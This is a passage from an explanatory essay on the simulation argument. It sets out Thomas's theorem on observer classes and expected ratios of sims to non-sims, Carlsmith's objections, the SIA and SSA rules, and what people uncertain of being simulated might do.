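We are free to choose the class, because the conclusion doesn't mention it, but Thomas finds that a class that supports one of his premises tends to weaken another. A class of people with exactly your evidence is certainly admissible. But like Carlsmith's class of people with exactly your experiences, it may well contain hardly any sims, so the expected ratio will be low. If the class contains most people who have ever lived, the expected ratio may be very high, but the rest of your evidence may matter a great deal. Arguments from High ratio face the same difficulty.

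His main example concerns the universe around us. Suppose that you are a non-sim and that, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson holds, your evidence is whatever you know. We would normally say you know that your universe is more than ten billion years old and that vast stretches of it were lifeless for much of that time. Most simulated universes are probably not like that, because simulators can take shortcuts.

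If we restrict the class to people whose universe really is vast and mostly lifeless, it will contain few sims, and the expected ratio will be low. If we don't, you have further evidence that you are a non-sim, so the class is not admissible.

Weatherson had raised a similar problem about eyes. If our evidence includes the fact that light is irritating our eyes, a sim cannot have the same evidence, because a sim has no eyes. Thomas chose the distant universe as his example instead because Chalmers and Bostrom have a good answer to Weatherson's. When people in a sufficiently rich simulation talk about "eyes", they mean the organs that people in their world see with, and they do have those. They could much more easily be wrong about distant galaxies.

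One could also dispute the claim about the expected ratio. If one simulated universe in a million were vast and mostly lifeless, restricting the class would reduce the ratio a millionfold, and a ratio that started out large enough would still be large. But Bostrom points out that even simulators with immensely powerful computers could run a vastly greater number of simplified simulations than complete ones with the same computing resources, so the proportion could be far smaller than one in a million.

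Thomas sketches three other ways out without committing to any. One is to say that evidence consists of how things appear. A non-sim's evidence is then only that the universe *appears* vast and mostly lifeless. It appears that way to a great many sims too, so we can add this appearance to the definition of the class without excluding them. This removes the problem if we accept the theory of evidence, but Thomas prefers theories on which evidence can go beyond appearances. He also warns that the mathematics requires evidence to be a proposition, and it is not always clear which proposition states how things appear.

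Another way out is to accept that evidence is knowledge but deny that you know your universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Thomas can't simply borrow Bostrom's reply that learning that most people are sims would undermine such evidence, because he does not assume that most people are. Instead he defines the class by appearances alone and relies only on the second condition of admissibility. That condition seems safe, because if you are a non-sim, things are mostly as they appear. It gives

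Odds(SIM : NON | O) ≥ Exp(ratio | E, NON)

So if the expected ratio is high, appearances alone make it much more likely that you are a sim than a non-sim. And if no simulated universe is actually vast and mostly lifeless, appearances alone make it very unlikely that your universe is. Thomas suggests that you can't know something that appearances alone make so unlikely, though he admits he has no compelling argument for this. The obvious reply, for someone who thinks your evidence is what you know, is that a non-sim who looks at the sky has more evidence than appearances, so what appearances alone support doesn't settle what the non-sim knows.

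Thomas's remaining option is to let reasonable credence differ from what the evidence supports. He would then concede that if you are a non-sim, you can know that your universe is vast and mostly lifeless, and your evidence supports your being a non-sim. But you are badly placed to tell whether you are in that position, since appearances suggest that you aren't. It may therefore be reasonable to have a high credence in being a sim anyway, or to stop believing that the universe is as it seems. This fits the case of the scientist at the button, who would be unreasonable to feel certain that she is the original even if she is. Thomas would have to give up his official thesis, which is about what our evidence supports. But the opponent has to concede less here than on the other options, and the result is enough for someone who only wants to know what credence to have.

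### The secret lab

Even if High expectation is false on our present evidence, a discovery could make it true. Suppose you found a secret lab that was running quadrillions of whole-world simulations. Thomas says that Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene both hold that this discovery should make you confident that you are a sim. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene makes the claim about people who can create simulations of their own, and says that they are the most likely to be in one. He quotes a 2006 article in which Bostrom reasoned that if we were about to switch on our own ancestor simulations, we would have very strong evidence against the first two of his three alternatives. Greene worries about this because simulators might shut down any simulated world that began running its own simulations.

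In 2021 Thomas only urged caution about this reasoning. In the published paper, Thomas claims to refute the idea that such a discovery *must* raise the odds. He asks how much more likely the discovery is for a sim than for a non-sim. If L is the discovery,

new odds = old odds × Pr(L | SIM, E) / Pr(L | NON, E)

The fraction on the right is called the Bayes factor, and the odds rise only if it is greater than 1. It may well be less than 1, because most simulated worlds probably don't contain many simulations, a point Thomas takes from the philosopher Peter Lewis. Suppose the people at the ground level create 100 simulated worlds, each of these creates 100 more, and the process stops there. Then 10,000 of the 10,101 worlds, or 99%, contain no simulations. A sim would rarely find a lab running other worlds, whereas people at the ground level certainly have one to find.

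This example supports Thomas's view about the direction of the change, but it also supports much of what Bostrom and Greene wanted to show. Suppose all the worlds have equal populations. Someone who knows about the arrangement starts with odds of 10,100 to 1 that they are a sim. On learning that their own world runs simulations, they know they could be in any of 100 simulated worlds or the one unsimulated world, so the odds fall to 100 to 1. Somebody else might start with 90% credence that there are no sims and 10% in this arrangement. Their odds of being a sim are about 1 to 9, and the same discovery raises them to 100 to 1. So the discovery needn't raise the odds, but both people should end up confident that they are sims.

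That confidence depends on simulators allowing simulations within simulations. If simulators restrict or end civilisations that use too much computing power, most civilisations might be what Bostrom calls "leaf nodes", which are simulated but never run genuine simulations of their own. If no simulated civilisation ever ran one, finding a working lab would prove that you were at the ground level.

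Perhaps you would learn only that there *appears* to be such a lab. You would see and hear the computers but have no direct access to what was going on inside them. Simulators could easily fake this experience, and Thomas sees no reason why a sim should be much more likely to have it than a non-sim.

He also explains the result in terms of the observer class. If we keep the old class, the discovery may make the expected ratio high, but the class may no longer be admissible, because we now have relevant evidence that most of its members lack. If we narrow the class to people whose worlds run many simulations, the expected ratio need not be higher than before. In the example with 10,101 worlds, the ratio is 10,100 in the old class and 100 in the new one.

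Greene's main case escapes much of this criticism. Margaret, a computer scientist, has written a program to run millions of simulations of her past life, each indistinguishable from her real life to the Margaret inside it, and she has to decide whether to start it. Any simulated Margaret who starts her own copy of the program will be shut down, but she can face the decision before that happens. Greene concludes that if Margaret expects to start the program, she should believe that she is a sim. A great many sims may share her evidence up to the moment she decides, which is not true of someone who comes across a lab simulating other people's worlds. Thomas allows that the situation may be more complicated when the simulations contain people with exactly your experiences.

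## How the rest of one's credences should change

Carlsmith accepts Thomas's theorem but thinks we can reject the high expected ratio that Thomas puts into it. His objection is easiest to follow with three hypotheses:

- Originals: sims greatly outnumber non-sims in our observer class, and we are non-sims.
- Simulated: sims greatly outnumber non-sims in our observer class, and we are sims.
- No sims: there are few sims or none, and we are non-sims.

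Before thinking about simulation arguments, someone might give 1% to Originals, 99% to No sims and almost nothing to Simulated. Carlsmith and Thomas agree that these credences have to change. If Originals and Simulated involve a million sims for every non-sim, Simulated must be a million times more likely than Originals.

Thomas's conclusion follows if we give some credence to Simulated while keeping our credences in Originals and No sims in their old ratio of 1 to 99. Simulated is then about ten thousand times more likely than the other two together. Carlsmith replies that we need not keep that ratio. We could leave our credence in No sims almost unchanged and move nearly all our credence in Originals to Simulated.

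Carlsmith points out that we have to disagree with our old forecast anyway, because it gave 1% to Originals and the Core constraint allows at most about one in a million. Since the forecast ignored simulation arguments, he sees no reason to prioritize preserving what it implied about the future of non-sims. Thomas thanks Carlsmith in the 2024 article but doesn't discuss this objection.

### A million sims for every non-sim

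Neither author gives the following figures, which illustrate how far apart the two revisions are. Suppose "No sims" means that there are no sims at all.

Assigning 1 unit of probability to Originals, 99 to No sims and 1,000,000 to Simulated keeps the old proportion. The total is 1,000,100 units, so the credence in being a sim is about 99.99%.

The alternative is to keep the credence that there are many sims at 1% and divide that 1% between Originals and Simulated. Simulated gets nearly all of it, and Originals gets about one in a hundred million.

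| | Keep the 1 to 99 proportion | Keep 1% on there being many sims |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| Simulated | 99.99% | 1% |
| No sims | 0.01% | 99% |
| Expected ratio if we are non-sims | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Both columns are consistent with Thomas's theorem. In the left column, the odds of being a sim are 10,000 to 1 and the expected ratio is 10,000. In the right column, the odds are about 1 to 99 and the expected ratio is about 0.01. So the dispute is over High expectation, the premise that the expected ratio is high if we are non-sims.

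Carlsmith concedes that Thomas has found a real further constraint. For every observer class that meets his three conditions, you must either expect a low ratio of sims to non-sims on the assumption that you are a non-sim, or be practically certain that you are a sim. Carlsmith finds it reasonable to expect a high ratio and reasonable to keep some serious credence in being a non-sim, but you can't consistently do both. Likewise, if you expected a high ratio of non-sims to sims on the assumption that you are a sim, you would have to be practically certain that you are a non-sim.

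### Four ways to revise

Carlsmith also works through a fuller example. Someone starts out sure that they are a non-sim, but gives 20% credence to High ratio. They are 99% sure of Bostrom's claims about computing power and have no doubt that the stars they see are real. Carlsmith describes four ways to revise these credences, assuming for simplicity that a sim's stars are fake. All the figures are approximate.

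| Credence that | Before | Keep High ratio | Drop High ratio | Allow for ignorant sims | Keep the forecast for non-sims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| we are sims | 0% | 20% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| High ratio is true | 20% | 20% | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| the computing claims are true | 99% | 99% | 99% | 80% | 100% |
| the stars we see are real | 100% | 80% | 100% | 64% | 0% |

Keeping one's credence in High ratio at 20% is closest to what Bostrom seems to have in mind. But it involves the selective scepticism that Birch complained of, since we trust the claims about computing more than the claims about the stars. Dropping High ratio avoids this, but Carlsmith finds it dogmatic. He compares it to the scientist in the white room deciding that her button must be about to malfunction, because otherwise she would probably be a sim.

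Allowing for ignorant sims means giving 20% credence to our being in a simulation run in a world where Bostrom's computing claims are false. If we are sims, the claims then have only a 16/36, or about 44%, chance of being true. This fits the idea that sims know little about the computers that run them. But it also considerably raises our credence that we are sims, and the simulation argument itself does not support that increase. Thomas's revision keeps the forecast for non-sims, which makes it almost certain that the stars are fake. Carlsmith says he doesn't know which revision is right.

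Someone who raises their credence in being a sim might also have to raise their credence in other sceptical possibilities, such as being a brain in a vat. This follows if a situation as strange as a simulation could just as easily be strange in some other way. Carlsmith would have found that assumption plausible before he considered simulation arguments. He now thinks we can give it up, because the arguments may be strong evidence that if our situation is strange, it is a simulation.

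### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

The two revisions in the million-sim example match two rival rules for reasoning from the fact that you exist. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) favours worlds that contain more people with your evidence. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) favours worlds where people with your evidence make up a larger share of a chosen reference class.

Suppose that, before taking your own existence into account, you give a probability of 1% to a world with a million sims per non-sim, and 99% to a world with the same number of non-sims and no sims. Suppose also that evidence like yours is equally common among sims and non-sims. Under SIA, you multiply the 1% by 1,000,001, because the world with sims has 1,000,001 times as many people in your position. Sims then have a weight of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and non-sims have a weight of 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.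 The odds that you are a sim are 10,000 to 1, the same as on Thomas's revision.

Under SSA, with the observer class as the reference class, people with your evidence make up the same share of the class in both worlds, so your credences stay at 1% for the world with sims and 99% for the other. If you are in the world with sims, you are almost certainly one of them, so your credence in being a sim is about 1%.

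Carlsmith's alternative to Thomas's revision follows from SSA. This is awkward, because he argues in the first chapter of his thesis that SIA is the better rule. His reply still shows that the Core constraint alone doesn't lead to Thomas's conclusion. But someone who accepts SIA and starts from these probabilities cannot take credence only from Originals.

But Carlsmith is wary of applying SIA to the real world. He thinks it makes you certain that the universe is infinite, and he has no way to say which of two infinite worlds contains more people like you. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#152*; Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris 2023), he illustrates the difficulty with numbered rooms. If you are in one of ten rooms, you can give each room 10%, but if the rooms go on forever, you cannot give them all the same positive credence, because the total would exceed 100%.

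Even among finite worlds, he doubts that SIA would favour ordinary ancestor simulations, because it might instead favour worlds whose civilisations are obsessed with simulating exactly this moment of your life. These are good reasons to distrust the 99.99% figure, but they don't support a figure of 1%.

The 1% figure also depends on the reference class. Carlsmith observes that worlds with many sims also contain technologically mature civilisations, whose ordinary citizens probably outnumber the sims. If the reference class includes those citizens, finding yourself at an early stage of history is evidence against such worlds. If there are a thousand citizens for every sim, and humanity in the world without sims dies out before it has any such citizens, the credence in being a sim falls from 1% to about 0.001%. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Carlsmith says he is drawn to this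 reasoning, although he rejects the principle behind it.

The case of the scientist at the button shows what is wrong with the SSA result. In one version, she will press the button only if a ten-sided die comes up 1, and pressing it will create a billion copies of her instead of nine. Suppose she gives 10% to the die coming up 1, and nearly all of that 10% to being a sim. If she then learns for certain that she is the original, she must give a 1 a probability of about one in nine billion, even though the die is fair and she hasn't rolled it. If she had kept the old proportion, she would give it a probability of one in ten, which is clearly right. Carlsmith objected that dropping High ratio resembles deciding in advance that the die won't come up 1, but his own alternative has the same fault once she knows she is a non-sim.

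Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, asks how far known chances should fix our credences. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, on which our credences should usually match the chances we know, and develops a version of it to defuse the Doomsday Argument. According to that argument, humanity will probably die out fairly soon, because if it had a long and populous future, we would be surprisingly early. The scientist who becomes sure that the die won't come up 1 reasons in much the same way, and a principle that ties her credence to the known chance would rule out her conclusion.

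The principle is less useful for our own future, because nobody knows the objective chance that our descendants will run simulations. A figure like 1% is only a judgement based on patchy evidence, and such a judgement is easier to revise in light of a philosophical argument than our credence in rolling a 1.

### A tiny probability of a great many sims

Carlsmith's best case against Thomas is a version of 21st-century Earth where all the evidence suggests that nobody will ever run a simulation. The universe is finite and has no other life. Simulations appear to need more resources than even very advanced civilisations would have, and the brain appears to depend on quantum structures that each have free will. The world government has bound itself never to run sims, and everyone is horrified by the idea from the moment they can think. A giant asteroid will very probably kill everyone anyway.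 The best forecasters, who assume they are not sims, still give a one-in-a-billion chance that this evidence is misleading and that humanity will run a billion billion ancestor simulations.

The expected ratio is then 10^18 × 10^-9 = 10^9, so by Thomas's theorem these people are at least a billion times more likely to be sims than non-sims. If further evidence made the simulations a thousand times less likely, the odds would still be a million to one.

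Carlsmith has called this kind of reasoning an "epistemic Pascal's mugging". It lets a tiny probability of an enormous population determine what you should believe, much as an ordinary Pascal's mugging lets a tiny probability of an enormous payoff determine what you should do.

He agrees that the conclusion follows from the forecasters' figures, so he rejects the figures. Under the Core constraint, their credence that they are non-sims in a world with so many sims can be at most one in 10^18, but they put it at about one in 10^9. To bring the expected ratio below 1, however, they would have to be more than 10^18 to 1 confident that, if they are non-sims, the simulations will never happen. No study of asteroids, brains or computers could justify that much confidence, so it would have to come from the simulation argument itself. Carlsmith has admitted that this is presumptuous, though he finds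 it less presumptuous than being certain of being a sim on an Earth like that one.

Carlsmith's own Type 2 argument can lead to the same conclusion. A world where an advanced civilisation runs a billion billion simulations of Earths that look just like the forecasters' may be much less likely to begin with than the forecasters' world taken at face value. But unless it is about a billion billion times less likely, anyone with the forecasters' evidence should think they are probably in the world with the simulations. Carlsmith can avoid this by using Type 2 arguments only to compare worlds with equal numbers of people, as in his example of the red and blue jackets. This restriction lets us give the larger world as low a prior probability as we like, but it doesn't tell us how low it should be.

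### The president and the janitor

Carlsmith denies that the simulation argument implies that a remarkable life is evidence of being in a simulation. Some people think it is evidence, since simulators would presumably be more interested in some people than in others. Carlsmith discusses this in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, using the example of Elon Musk and a janitor in Des Moines.

Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with a probability of 50%. In one, humanity dies out without running any simulations. In the other, it runs 1,000 simulations of its whole early history and another million of the president alone. If the second world is real, a janitor from that early history has 1,000 simulated counterparts and should be about 99.9% sure of being a sim, while the president has about a million and should be about 99.9999% sure. But each gives the second world a probability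 of only 50%, so their overall credences in being a sim are about 49.95% and 49.99995%.

Under SIA, both credences rise, to about 99.8% for the janitor and 99.9998% for the president, so the gap is still small. SSA widens the gap if the reference class is everyone, simulated or not, who seems to live on today's Earth, and the president is the only conscious person in the extra million simulations. Presidents then make up about a thousand times larger a share of the class in the world with simulations. The president's credence in being a sim rises to about 99.9%, while the janitor's stays near 50%. Carlsmith allows that more complicated reasoning of this kind might give an unusual person some extra evidence of being a sim, but he thinks the idea has far more influence than the work done on it justifies.

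### What non-sims should expect and do

The Core constraint nearly rules out the possibility that we are non-sims whose future will be full of sims like us. Carlsmith goes further and is suspicious of any hypothesis on which he is a non-sim and sims of any kind greatly outnumber people in early history. The constraint still allows a long future in which our descendants settle space but make few sims.

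The two revisions also have different implications for what non-sims should prepare for. If we keep the old proportion, a non-sim should still assign a 1% chance to a future full of sims, which might be worth planning for. If we take the credence from Originals alone, that chance is only about one in a hundred million.

Carlsmith stresses that he has thought much less about what to do than about the argument. He distinguishes what we should do if we knew we were sims from what we should do now, when we are only less sure than before that we aren't. Knowing we were sims would probably matter a good deal, especially to longtermists. But he thinks that for someone who is only uncertain and wants to do good impartially, a reasonable first approximation is to act like a "basement person" (a non-sim).

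His main reason is that a non-sim living early in history can affect far more than a sim probably can. Even if the odds are 10,000 to 1 that we are sims, the non-sim possibility matters more if our choices would have over 10,000 times as much effect there, as they might with an astronomical number of future lives at stake. This means acting on a small probability of enormous stakes, so it will not persuade anyone who distrusts such reasoning in general. Wiblin also points out in the interview that more depends on what sims do if many similar sims make the same choice as we do.

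Carlsmith's other reason, which doesn't depend on comparing the stakes, is that we would want people who seem to have great influence to take seriously the possibility that they really do. It would be frightening if the most powerful people became more confident of being sims the more power they had. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Carlsmith imagines Petrov deciding that such a pivotal moment must be simulated, and that he had better do something interesting so that nobody switches the simulation off.
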